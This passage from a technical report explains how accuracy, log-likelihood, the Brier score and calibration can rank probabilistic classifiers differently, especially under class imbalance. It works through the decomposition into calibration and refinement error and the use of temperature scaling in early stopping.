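# Accuracy, Log-Likelihood and Calibration under Class Imbalance

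## What accuracy, log-likelihood and calibration each measure

A probabilistic classifier takes a case, such as a chest X-ray or an email, and returns a probability for each class the case might belong to. People usually measure its quality by accuracy, log-likelihood or calibration. Accuracy is the share of test cases whose highest-probability class is the true class. Negative log-likelihood (NLL), also called log loss or cross-entropy, is the average over test cases of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the true class. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match outcome frequencies. For example, if a classifier is well calibrated, about 70% of the patients it gives a 70% chance of illness should be ill. All three measures are computed from the same outputs, but they can rank two classifiers in opposite orders. This can happen in more ways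 when the classes are imbalanced, meaning that some are much rarer than others.

### Scoring four patients

Suppose classifier A estimates the probability that a patient has some disease, and doctors later establish the truth for four patients.

| Patient | Truth | Predicted probability of illness | Probability of the true class | Top class correct? | Minus log of true-class probability | Squared error |
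|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ill | 0.90 | 0.90 | yes | 0.105 | 0.01 |
| 2 | healthy | 0.20 | 0.80 | yes | 0.223 | 0.04 |
| 3 | healthy | 0.40 | 0.60 | yes | 0.511 | 0.16 |
| 4 | ill | 0.30 | 0.30 | no | 1.204 | 0.49 |
| Mean | | | | 75% | 0.511 | 0.175 |

The accuracy is 75% and the NLL is 0.511. The last column gives the Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, with illness coded as 1 and health as 0. Lower is better for both NLL and the Brier score. Undoing the logarithm makes an NLL easier to interpret. Here $e^{-0.511}$ is 0.6, the geometric mean of the four probabilities that A assigned to the true outcomes.

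If A had given patient 4 a 1% chance of illness instead of 30%, the accuracy would still be 75%, since A was wrong about that patient anyway. The Brier score would rise from 0.175 to 0.298, and the NLL from 0.511 to 1.361, with most of that total coming from patient 4. A squared error can never exceed 1, whereas minus the logarithm grows without limit as the probability of the true class approaches zero.

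With more than two classes, the Brier score sums the squared differences over all classes. This form ranges from 0 to 2, and for a binary outcome it is twice the one-probability form in the table. Papers use both forms, so a Brier score of 0.2 in one paper may be equivalent to 0.1 in another.

### Proper scoring rules

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau devised the Brier score for weather forecasts. He was concerned that forecasters would shade their forecasts to suit whatever system graded them, and in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) he wanted a scheme that would "influence the forecaster in no undesirable way". The paper scores ten real forecasts of rain, which fell on three of the ten occasions. The forecaster got 0.19 on the version of the score that sums over both classes. Someone with no skill, who gave a 30% chance of rain every time, would have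 got 0.42.

Someone who instead declared "no rain" with certainty every time would have scored 0.60. Yet both unskilled forecasters have the same accuracy, 70%, because each always gives "no rain" the higher probability. Brier concluded that a forecaster without skill should state the long-run frequencies instead of just naming the most common class.

The general idea behind this is the proper scoring rule. Let $q$ be the true probabilities and $p$ the reported ones. A score in which lower is better is proper if reporting $p = q$ minimizes its expected value when outcomes are drawn from $q$. It is strictly proper if no other report achieves that minimum. I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score in 1952, and *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery; technical report 2005, journal article 2007) is the standard modern treatment.

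For a binary outcome, two lines of algebra show that log loss is strictly proper. The expected loss from reporting $p$ when the true probability is $q$, and its derivative, are

$$L(p) = -q\ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

$$L'(p) = \frac{p-q}{p(1-p)}$$

The derivative is negative when $p$ is below $q$ and positive when $p$ is above it, so the loss has a single minimum, at $p = q$. The Brier score also has its only minimum there, which is easier to see because its expected value is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$ and only the first term depends on $p$.

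Log loss is proper even with three or more classes, although on any single case it ignores how a classifier divides the probability it did not give to the true class. Propriety concerns the average loss over many cases. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) discusses this objection using two predictions, (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), which have the same loss on a case from class 1. If the true probabilities are (0.8, 0.2, 0), one case in five comes from class 2, and the average loss is 0.500 for the correct prediction and 0.639 for the other.

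Some plausible scores reward forecasters for reporting something other than the true probability. One example is the probability the forecaster gave to the true class, so that a forecast of 0.7 for that class scores 0.7. If an event has a true probability of 0.7, the expected score for reporting $p$ is $0.3 + 0.4p$. This is highest at $p = 1$, so the forecaster does best on average by claiming certainty.

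Gneiting and Raftery class accuracy as proper but not strictly proper, because reporting the true probability maximizes expected accuracy but other reports can do equally well. For the same event, with a true probability of 0.7, reports of 0.51, 0.70 and 0.99 all have an expected accuracy of 70% because they are all above one half. Their expected log losses are 0.685, 0.611 and 1.389. With many classes, the prediction changes where the two most probable classes tie, which can be far below one half, but accuracy is still unaffected by changes in the reported probabilities that leave the most probable class the same.

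*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) sets out a result that relates accuracy to two strictly proper scores, the Brier score and log loss. In this result, a decision-maker acts whenever the predicted probability exceeds a threshold $\theta$, and incurs a penalty of $2\theta$ for each false alarm and $2(1-\theta)$ for each missed event. At $\theta = 1/2$ both penalties equal 1, so the average penalty is the error rate, or one minus the accuracy. Under mild technical conditions, every proper score for a binary outcome is a weighted sum of these penalties over all thresholds. Accuracy puts all its weight on the threshold 0.5, while the Brier score weights all thresholds equally. Log loss weights them in proportion to $1/(\theta(1-\theta))$, so a threshold of 0.01 counts about 25 times as much as a threshold of 0.5.

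Researchers disagree about whether the log score should give so much weight to probabilities near zero and one. The economist Reinhard Selten, quoted by Dimitriadis and colleagues, objected that under the log score it is "an unforgivable sin" to give zero probability to something that then happens. But the difference between a risk of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 matters a lot to anyone deciding whom to screen for a disease, and it barely changes the Brier score. More data will not settle which score to use. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) points out that strictly proper scores agree on the perfect forecaster but can rank imperfect ones differently, even with infinitely many cases.

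### Calibration, for two classes and for more

NLL and the Brier score attach a number to each case. Calibration exists only for groups of cases. A binary classifier $f$ is calibrated if, for every probability $s$ that it outputs,

$$P(Y = 1 \mid f(X) = s) = s$$

where $X$ is the case and $Y$ its outcome. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, gives the simplest illustration: ten cases at a confidence of 0.7, of which the classifier gets seven right. Real classifiers rarely output the same number twice, so in practice analysts group similar predictions into bins, and the resulting figure is only an estimate of the true calibration error.

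Good calibration and high accuracy can each occur without the other. A classifier that gives every patient the population's rate of disease is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish one patient from another. A classifier that always assigns a probability of 0.6 to the correct class is 100% accurate but badly calibrated, since its 60% predictions are correct every time.

Calibration has three common definitions when there are more than two classes. Top-label calibration considers only the highest predicted probability, and requires that when this probability is $s$, the top class is right a share $s$ of the time. Classwise calibration applies the binary definition to each class against the rest, so that $P(Y = k \mid f_k(X) = s) = s$ for every class $k$, where $f_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. Full calibration conditions on the whole probability vector. For example, among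 all cases given the prediction (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the three classes should occur 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) describes the top-label form as a single binary problem of whether the top class was right, and the classwise form as one binary problem per class.

Top-label calibration is the most common form in machine learning, and it can hide the errors that matter under imbalance. Suppose a classifier has a confidence of 0.8 on each of 1,000 cases. It predicts a common class for 900 of them and is right 738 times, or 82%. It predicts a rare class for the other 100 and is right 62 times. Overall it is right 800 times in 1,000, so its top-label calibration is perfect, yet its predictions of the rare class are right only 62% of the time. This example works with just two classes, so top-label calibration is weaker than the other two definitions even in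 the binary case, although Silva Filho and colleagues describe all three as equivalent there.

*Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) proposes closing this gap by conditioning on the predicted class as well as the confidence. The paper calls this stricter version "top-label" calibration and the looser one "confidence calibration". In this report, "top-label" has the looser, more common meaning.

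*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, ranks the definitions by strength, with top-label the weakest and full the strongest. That is a fair rule of thumb, but classwise calibration does not strictly guarantee the top-label kind. Silva Filho and colleagues construct a counterexample from 40 cases in four groups of ten:

| Predicted probabilities for classes 1, 2 and 3 | Actual numbers in classes 1, 2 and 3 |
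|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 4, 2, 4 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 3, 4, 3 |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0.0 | 5, 5, 0 |
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 2, 7, 1 |

Class 1 has a predicted probability of 0.4 in the two middle rows, and 8 of those 20 cases (40%) belong to it, which matches the prediction. The predicted probabilities for every class match the observed shares in the same way. But in the top two rows, where the highest probability is 0.4, the class with that probability is correct in only 4 + 3 = 7 of 20 cases, or 35%. Full calibration fails in every row.

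Full calibration implies the other two and would be the natural requirement, but the number of distinct probability vectors makes it impractical to check when there are many classes. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves that the number of cases needed to tell a fully calibrated classifier from one that is far from calibrated grows exponentially with the number of classes. With a hundred classes, only the weaker forms can be measured.

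### Class priors and test sets

The class prior is the share of each class in a dataset or population, usually called the base rate when the outcome is binary. The imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. Data are long-tailed when a few "head" classes hold most of the cases and many "tail" classes hold a handful each. Researchers often make such datasets by removing cases from a balanced one so that class sizes shrink by a constant factor from one class to the next. *Mini-batch Sampling Strategies for Long-Tailed Image Classification* (2026) describes this scheme.

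For example, a dataset might have 100 classes, with 500 images in the largest and an imbalance ratio of 100. Each class is then about 95.5% the size of the next larger one, the smallest has 5 images, and the dataset has roughly 10,900 images in total. The prior of the largest class is 4.6% and that of the smallest is 0.046%. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) follows a common convention in which head classes have more than 100 training images and tail classes have fewer than 20. By that standard, this dataset has 35 head classes, 30 tail classes and 35 in between.

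A natural test set keeps the class shares of the population, while a balanced one has equal numbers of each class. Researchers working on long-tailed images mostly train models on imbalanced data and test them on balanced data. A hospital's test set is more likely to be natural. Some studies use both. *GazeLT* (2025), for example, which classifies diseases in chest X-rays, reports plain average accuracy on a balanced test set and balanced accuracy on an imbalanced one.

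Balanced accuracy is the average of the per-class accuracies, so every class counts equally however rare it is. Suppose 90% of cases are healthy and 10% ill, and a classifier is right about 95% of the healthy and 40% of the ill. On a test set with these proportions, its accuracy is 89.5% and its balanced accuracy is 67.5%. Its ordinary accuracy on a balanced test set would also be 67.5%, provided the healthy and ill cases came from the same populations as before. Reweighting the per-class accuracies can therefore show how accuracy would change on a test set with different class proportions.

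A classifier that gives everyone a 10% chance of illness is calibrated on the natural test set, where 10% are ill, but badly miscalibrated on the balanced one, where half are, even though its outputs are the same. A calibration error or an NLL therefore means little without knowing the test set's class prior and the prior the classifier's probabilities were meant for.

### One classifier ahead on accuracy, the other on NLL

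Classifier B gives the same four patients probabilities of illness of 0.90, 0.20, 0.52 and 0.48. It agrees with A on patients 1 and 2, but its probabilities for patients 3 and 4 are just on the wrong side of one half.

| | Accuracy | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 75% | 0.511 | 0.175 |
| Classifier B | 50% | 0.449 | 0.148 |

A has higher accuracy than B but does worse on log loss and squared error. B made two errors, but in both it gave the true class a probability just under 0.50. Over patients 3 and 4, B's log losses add up to 1.468 and A's to 1.715, because A gave the true class a probability of only 0.60 for patient 3 and 0.30 for patient 4. The squared errors for the same two patients add up to 0.541 for B and 0.65 for A.

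Accuracy and log loss can also rank real forecasts differently. Dimitriadis and colleagues compare four systems that predicted solar flares a day ahead in 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecast had an error rate of 27.3%, against 27.5% for one from Trinity College Dublin, though this gap is too small to rely on. The Korean forecast also had the better Brier score, 0.184 against 0.193. But its mean log loss was infinite, against 0.587 for Dublin's. A single flare on a day with a forecast probability of zero makes the mean infinite. The measures can also agree, and the forecast from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration was best on all three. *Convergence-Aware Pareto Selection of Covariate Scaling Transformations for Markov Deterioration Hazard Models* (2026), a study of bridge inspections, found data-scaling methods with equal accuracy whose log losses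 differed by an order of magnitude.

With two classes, such reversals arise only through averaging. A correct prediction puts more than half the probability on the true class and a wrong one puts less, so every correct case scores better than every wrong case. With three or more classes, a wrong prediction can score better than a correct one. The prediction (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) is correct if class 1 is true, and its Brier score, summed over classes, is 0.653. The prediction (0.51, 0.49, 0) is wrong if class 2 is true, but its score is better, at 0.520. Ahmadian (2026), in *Minimal Superior Penalties*, regards this ordering as a fault in a score that people use to decide which version of a model to keep, and removes it by adding a penalty for every misclassification. One can equally defend the ordering, since the wrong prediction put more probability on the true class, 0.49 against 0.34. In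 the paper's own experiments, larger penalties gave no benefit distinguishable from noise.

None of these scores shows why a classifier with better accuracy than another has worse NLL. Its probabilities may be too extreme or not extreme enough, which an adjustment after training can fix. Or they may carry less information about which class each case belongs to, and no such adjustment will help. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) explains that NLL is exactly the sum of a calibration error and a refinement error, which correspond to these two faults respectively.

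## How log-likelihood divides into calibration error and refinement error

The division comes from grouping test cases by the prediction they receive. Let $f(X)$ be the vector of class probabilities a classifier gives to case $X$, and let $C$ be the true class frequencies among all cases with the same prediction. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on many days, and rain falls on 40% of them, then $f(X)$ is (0.3, 0.7) on those days and $C$ is (0.4, 0.6). A classifier is fully calibrated when $f(X)$ and $C$ are always equal.

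Take all the cases with one prediction $p$, and call their class frequencies $c$. Their expected NLL is

$$-\sum_k c_k\ln p_k \;=\; \sum_k c_k\ln\frac{c_k}{p_k} \;-\; \sum_k c_k\ln c_k$$

The right-hand side adds $\sum_k c_k\ln c_k$ and then subtracts it again. Its first sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(c\,\|\,p)$, which is zero when $p$ equals $c$ and positive otherwise. The rest is the entropy $H(c)$, a measure of how mixed the outcomes are. It is zero if all the cases belong to one class and $\ln 2$, or 0.693, if they divide evenly between two. For the days with a 30% forecast, the expected NLL is 0.696, of which 0.023 is KL divergence and 0.673 is entropy. Averaging over all the predictions a classifier makes gives

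$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{NLL}] \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}(C\,\|\,f(X))]}_{\text{calibration error}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[H(C)]}_{\text{refinement error}}$$

The Brier score divides in the same way. For a binary outcome $Y$, with $f(X)$ and $C$ now standing for the probability and the frequency of class 1,

$$\mathbb{E}[(f(X)-Y)^2] \;=\; \mathbb{E}[(f(X)-C)^2] \;+\; \mathbb{E}[C(1-C)]$$

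Berta and colleagues trace this version to Frederick Sanders in 1963. Bröcker's *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) derives the equivalent for every strictly proper score and any finite number of classes. For any such score, the refinement error is the average score a forecaster would get by reporting $C$, and the calibration error is the average extra loss from reporting $f(X)$ instead. The calibration error therefore depends on the score. For the 30% forecasts, it is 0.023 under log loss and 0.01 under the Brier score.

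Under log loss, the calibration error can be infinite, but the refinement error is at most $\ln K$, the maximum entropy of $K$ classes. The Korean solar flare forecast had an infinite log loss, so its calibration error must have been infinite.

### Uncertainty and sharpness

The refinement error depends on the data as well as on the classifier. If $\pi$ is the class prior of the test population, then

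$$\mathbb{E}[H(C)] \;=\; \underbrace{H(\pi)}_{\text{uncertainty}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}(C\,\|\,\pi)]}_{\text{sharpness}}$$

Uncertainty is the NLL of predicting the class prior for every case, and is the same for all classifiers on a given population. Sharpness, which Bröcker calls resolution, increases as the frequencies $C$ move further from the prior. Under log loss it equals the mutual information between the prediction and the outcome.

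Brier's ten rain forecasts, scored over both classes, illustrate the decomposition. A constant 30% forecast scores 0.42, all of it uncertainty, because this forecast was calibrated and a constant forecast has no sharpness. Constant certainty of "no rain" scores 0.60, which is the same 0.42 plus a calibration error of 0.18. The real forecaster scored 0.19, so the sharpness of those forecasts exceeded their calibration error by 0.23.

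### The loss that the best recalibration would remove

Recalibration means fitting a function, on held-out data, that maps a finished model's probabilities to better ones. Berta and colleagues prove that the calibration error is exactly the loss that the best possible recalibration would remove, and the refinement error is the loss that would remain. Writing $\mathrm{Risk}$ for the expected loss and $g$ for any function from probability vectors to probability vectors,

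$$\text{refinement error} = \min_g \mathrm{Risk}(g\circ f)$$

$$\text{calibration error} = \mathrm{Risk}(f) - \min_g \mathrm{Risk}(g\circ f)$$

For log loss, this follows from the decomposition. Cases that share a prediction $p$ also share the recalibrated prediction $g(p)$, so their expected loss becomes $\mathrm{KL}(c\,\|\,g(p)) + H(c)$. The best choice is $g(p) = c$, which makes the KL term zero and leaves only the entropy. The theorem holds for every proper loss and any number of classes.

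The identity also lets analysts measure the two errors by fitting a recalibration function and recording how far the loss falls. This is an ordinary supervised learning problem, whereas estimating $C$ directly is impractical with many classes.

A recalibration function does not change the refinement error if it maps different predictions to different values, but it can increase the error if it merges predictions. Suppose a calibrated binary classifier gives its chosen class a probability of 0.99 on half the cases and 0.60 on the other half. Replacing both probabilities with their average, 0.795, would keep the classifier calibrated but raise its NLL from 0.365 to 0.507.

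Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, split the refinement error into a grouping term, for information in the features that the classifier's output has lost, and an irreducible term, for outcomes that the features do not determine. In their example, a feature takes two values equally often, and class 1 has a frequency of 90% with one value and 10% with the other. A classifier that ignores the feature and always outputs 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score of 0.25 is the sum of a grouping term of 0.16 and an irreducible term of 0.09. Its log loss of 0.693 is the sum of a grouping term of 0.368 and an irreducible term of 0.325. Recalibration cannot reduce either term. A better model could remove the grouping term, but lowering the irreducible term would require better features.

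Berta and colleagues show that the grouping term is zero whenever a classifier never gives two different inputs the same prediction. A program that assigned every possible image its own meaningless probability would meet this condition. If $g$ can be any function, it could use that probability to look up the image, so in theory the program's refinement error would be as low as that of the best possible classifier. Nobody could fit such a complicated $g$ from a few thousand cases, so any practical estimate of refinement error has to restrict $g$ to simple functions.

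### Two reversals with different causes

The decomposition can explain why one classifier has better accuracy and another has better NLL. Suppose two classes are equally common and each classifier is right equally often whichever class it predicts. Classifier M is right on 90% of cases and always assigns its predicted class a probability of 0.99. N is right on 85% and always assigns 0.85. R is right on 80% and always assigns 0.80. S assigns 0.99 on half the cases, where it is right 99% of the time, and 0.60 on the rest, where it is right 60% of the time.

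| Classifier | Accuracy | NLL | Calibration error | Refinement error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 90% | 0.470 | 0.144 | 0.325 |
| N | 85% | 0.423 | 0 | 0.423 |
| R | 80% | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| S | 79.5% | 0.365 | 0 | 0.365 |

(M's two errors add up to 0.470 before rounding.)

M has higher accuracy than N but worse NLL because it is miscalibrated. M is wrong on one case in ten, and each error has a loss of 4.605 because M gave the true class a probability of only 0.01. Changing M's 0.99 to 0.90 reduces its NLL to 0.325, well below N's, without changing any predicted class. Any probability between about 0.73 and 0.98 would give M a lower NLL than N, so M does not need to be exactly calibrated.

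M has a better Brier score than N even without recalibration, 0.098 against 0.128. Calibration error contributes $(0.99-0.90)^2 = 0.0081$ to M's score, or about 8% of the total. The same miscalibration accounts for 31% of M's log loss.

M also carries more information than N in a strict sense. Bröcker calls one forecast sufficient for another if randomizing the first can reproduce the statistical behaviour of the second. Reversing one in sixteen of M's predictions at random would make it right 85% of the time, like N. Among calibrated forecasts, a sufficient one does at least as well on every proper score. Bröcker warns that this guarantee fails for miscalibrated forecasts, because poor calibration can outweigh the extra information.

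R and S are both perfectly calibrated, so calibration cannot explain why R has the better accuracy and S the better NLL. S has the better NLL because of refinement. Unlike R, it separates easy cases from hard ones, and accuracy ignores that information. If doctors had time to check half of the cases by hand, they could choose the half where S gives 0.60 and find about 98% of its errors. With R they would have to choose at random and would find about half of its errors.

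Neither R nor S is sufficient for the other. Randomizing S's output cannot give 80% accuracy, and randomizing R's cannot give predictions that are right 99% of the time. Bröcker notes that the ranking can depend on the scoring rule in this situation. R has the lower average penalty for a decision-maker who acts when the predicted probability exceeds some threshold between 0.4 and 0.6, so a strictly proper score with nearly all its weight on those thresholds would rank R above S, as accuracy does. The Brier score, which weights all thresholds equally, is better for S (0.125) than for R (0.160).

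### How the two errors part during training

Neural networks can move towards M's condition as they train. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) followed a 110-layer image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. After 250 passes through the training data, they cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, to a tenth of its value. Test NLL and test error both dropped at once. The NLL then got worse, while the error rate kept improving, from 29% to 27%. They concluded that in such networks "overfitting manifests in probabilistic error rather than classification error". They explained that once a network classifies nearly all its training cases correctly, it can lower its training loss further by becoming more confident.

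Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out the mathematics for linear classifiers. If a classifier's boundary separates the training classes perfectly, doubling all its weights leaves the boundary unchanged but doubles every logit, the log-odds of the predicted probability. A training case with a predicted probability of 0.90 for its true class then gets 0.988, so the training loss falls. For a new case on the wrong side of the boundary, a probability of 0.10 for the true class becomes 0.012, and the loss rises from 2.3 to 4.4.

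No finite weights minimize the training loss here, so gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights indefinitely. Soudry and colleagues prove that the size of the weights grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. The direction of the weights, which alone determines the predicted classes, slowly approaches the one whose boundary leaves the widest margin between the training classes. If that boundary misclassifies even one validation case, the validation loss eventually grows logarithmically too.

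They saw the same pattern in a convolutional network on the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 while the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) studied logistic regression with many more weights than training cases. They proved that the expected NLL approaches the best achievable value if training stops early enough, but diverges to infinity if training runs to convergence. They point out that the error rate could still approach its optimum in the second case.

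A rising loss with a falling error rate suggests growing calibration error but does not prove it, as R and S show. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) reports calibration error and refinement error separately for a deep network. As the validation loss rose, validation accuracy remained constant. Refinement error stayed fairly flat, and calibration error accounted for the increase in loss.

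### Stopping on refinement error

Practitioners often use early stopping, keeping the version of a network from the epoch with the lowest validation loss. Berta and colleagues argue that this is a poor choice if calibration error and refinement error reach their minima at different epochs. The loss is then lowest at an epoch where neither error is as small as it could be. Since recalibration can reduce calibration error after training, they propose choosing the epoch with the lowest refinement error and recalibrating that version.

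They estimate the refinement error as the validation loss after temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's logits by one fitted number and so leaves the top class unchanged. Temperature scaling can fix M's overconfidence, since dividing its logits by 2.09 turns 0.99 into 0.90. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, they found that the calibration error reached its minimum well before the refinement error did. They trained this network without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to make the effect stronger, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary training.

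In *Post-Hoc Reversal*, Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024) had already found that adjustments after training can change which epoch is best. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 photographs labelled by people, in versions with about 0%, 17% and 40% of the labels wrong. The noisier the labels, the more the test loss overfitted compared with the error rate. In the noisiest version, the best temperature rose during training, a sign of growing overconfidence. Temperature scaling made the loss and error curves agree again. Ranjan and colleagues therefore recommended choosing epochs by their performance after such adjustments, but they did not connect the effect to refinement error.

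To test the proposal, Berta and colleagues trained two networks on each of three image datasets, ten times each, for 300 epochs. They held back 10% of the training images for validation. They applied temperature scaling to every final model, so only the choice of epoch differs. The table gives the average test NLL for three stopping rules, with accuracy in brackets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

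| Dataset and network | Lowest validation NLL | Highest validation accuracy | Lowest validation NLL after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.161 (94.6%) | 0.155 (95.1%) | 0.154 (95.1%) |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.123 (95.9%) | 0.122 (96.4%) | 0.120 (96.3%) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 1.015 (73.2%) | 1.001 (73.1%) | 0.983 (73.0%) |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0.798 (78.4%) | 0.791 (78.6%) | 0.771 (78.5%) |
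| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 0.120 (96.9%) | 0.124 (96.9%) | 0.119 (97.0%) |
| SVHN, WideResNet | 0.109 (97.3%) | 0.112 (97.3%) | 0.109 (97.3%) |

On CIFAR-100, stopping on the scaled loss reduced the NLL by about 3% compared with stopping on the raw loss, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. Accuracy barely changed, so the improvement was in something accuracy does not measure. On CIFAR-10, the gains in NLL are within the margin of error, though accuracy rose by about half a point. On SVHN, the two stopping rules did equally well.

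Berta and colleagues also tried the method on 196 tabular datasets, with boosted decision trees and two kinds of neural network. They used each criterion to choose both the epoch and one of 30 random settings of the training parameters. The method's advantage became clear only on datasets of at least about 10,000 cases, of which 1,600 were for validation. On the 65 datasets that large, the scaled loss was a better criterion than the raw loss more often than not. On average, selecting by raw loss gave the earliest epoch of all the criteria they compared, and selecting by accuracy gave a late one.

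Soudry and colleagues recommended watching the validation error rate instead of the validation loss. This keeps overconfidence from causing training to stop too early, but it also discards the information that separates S from R. In the tabular experiments, models chosen by accuracy often had poor NLL even after temperature scaling.

The minima also differ as the strength of weight decay varies. Guo and colleagues found that stronger weight decay continued to improve calibration well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. Berta and colleagues analyse a similar penalty in logistic regression, for two equally common classes whose features follow bell-shaped distributions. Here a classifier's refinement error depends only on the direction of its weights. They summarize that direction with a number $a$, the expertise level, and the error rate is $\Phi(-a/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard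 normal distribution function. The size of the weights, suitably measured, gives a confidence level $b$. The true log-odds of a case are the classifier's logit multiplied by $a/b$, so the classifier is calibrated when $a = b$, and otherwise temperature scaling corrects it exactly.

Nothing in training forces $a$ and $b$ to be equal. Berta and colleagues calculated both errors for large problems of this kind and found that the best penalty for each usually differed. As they relaxed the penalty, calibration error usually reached its minimum first when most features were about equally informative, while refinement error did so when there were a few good features among many poor ones. Choosing the penalty by refinement error reduced the final loss by 2% in one typical case and by up to 25% in the most favourable ones. The 25% is a theoretical prediction for an idealized model, and the gains on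 real images were much smaller.

All of this applies to models trained with many passes over the same data. Berta and colleagues note that large models trained in a single pass are often well calibrated, but that fine-tuning them on a smaller dataset can make them miscalibrated again.

### The limits of temperature scaling as a proxy

The loss after temperature scaling equals the refinement error only if the best recalibration is a temperature scaling. Otherwise, any calibration error that a single temperature cannot correct is counted as refinement error. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) shows that this remaining calibration error is exactly the average divergence between $C$ and the recalibrated prediction.

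They also measured how large it can be, using the predictions of 168 classifiers on tabular data with 3 to 26 classes. They used a separate model to generate new labels from known frequencies, so the true calibration error was known. Temperature scaling and a more flexible related method, structured matrix scaling, typically recovered only 4% to 14% of the squared calibration error. A recalibrator that added boosted decision trees to temperature scaling recovered 30%. These results are for squared error, and temperature scaling tends to work best on neural networks, which many of the classifiers were not. Still, the results are a reason to distrust the scaled loss as a measurement of refinement error.

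Choosing the epoch with the lowest loss after temperature scaling can still be a good stopping rule. If the calibration error that remains after scaling stays about the same from one epoch to the next, it does not affect which epoch looks best. And someone who plans to apply temperature scaling anyway wants the lowest loss after scaling, regardless of how much of it is calibration error and how much is refinement error.

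Fitting the temperature and measuring the loss on the same validation cases introduces a different bias, which makes the estimate too low. The effect is small when only one number is fitted. Berta and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation to separate the fitting from the measuring, and the results were no better. But they warn that the method can overfit small validation sets, and a more flexible recalibrator would make the overfitting worse.

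Class imbalance exposes a more basic weakness in using NLL after temperature scaling as a proxy for refinement error. Temperature scaling stretches or shrinks logits around zero, so a binary classifier's prediction of 0.5 stays at 0.5 whatever the temperature. Suppose 10% of patients are ill and a classifier gives every patient a 50% chance of illness. Its NLL is 0.693 before and after temperature scaling, so the proxy gives a refinement error of 0.693. But 0.368 of that is calibration error, which a recalibrator could remove by changing every 0.5 to 0.1. Berta and colleagues state that imbalanced data require an intercept, a constant that shifts all the logits up or down, in addition to rescaling.

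## What a rare class does to accuracy and to log-likelihood

Suppose that 1% of patients have a disease, in both the training and test data. One forecast gives every patient a 1% risk. A better model separates the patients into a high-risk group, which contains a tenth of them and has a risk of 8%, and the rest, who have a risk of 0.222%. Among 10,000 patients, 80 of the 1,000 in the high-risk group are ill, as are 20 of the other 9,000.

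| | Accuracy | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for everyone | 99% | 0.0560 | 0.0099 |
| Two risk groups | 99% | 0.0421 | 0.0094 |

The model puts 80% of the ill patients in a group that makes up a tenth of the population. Its accuracy is still 99%, because neither it nor the constant forecast ever gives illness a probability above 50%. Its NLL is 25% lower than the constant forecast's, and its Brier score is about 5.5% lower. Both forecasts are calibrated, so the improvement comes entirely from lower refinement error.

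### When the most accurate rule never predicts the rare class

A classifier maximizes accuracy by choosing the most probable class for each case, which with two classes means predicting illness only when its probability exceeds 50%. By Bayes' rule, the odds of illness are the prior odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common the patient's features are among the ill as among the healthy. At a base rate of 1%, the prior odds are 1 to 99, so the likelihood ratio must exceed 99 for illness to be more probable than health. Being in the high-risk group has a likelihood ratio of only 8.6. If no patient's features reach 99, even a classifier that used everyone's true risk would never predict illness, and no other rule could be more accurate.

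A doctor who diagnosed everyone in the high-risk group as ill would be right about 80 patients and wrong about 920. Accuracy would fall from 99% to 90.6%, but balanced accuracy would rise from 50% to 85.4%. At this base rate, balanced accuracy counts one error on an ill patient as much as 99 errors on healthy patients.

With many classes, a classifier can predict a rare class whose probability is below 50%, but that probability must still be higher than those of the common classes. If the imbalance ratio is 100, an image's features must be more than 100 times as common in the smallest class as in the largest for the smallest to be the more probable of the two. In the 100-class dataset described earlier, the 30 tail classes together make up about 3% of the images, so a classifier that never predicts them loses at most about 3 points of accuracy on a natural test set. Developers often respond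 by training on altered class shares, which changes the predicted probabilities as well as the predicted classes.

Accuracy is still the usual measure in machine learning. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of the three, more than half of the papers on binary classification reported accuracy. Scores such as the Brier score and log loss appeared in fewer than 15% of papers.

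### Scores as averages over decisions

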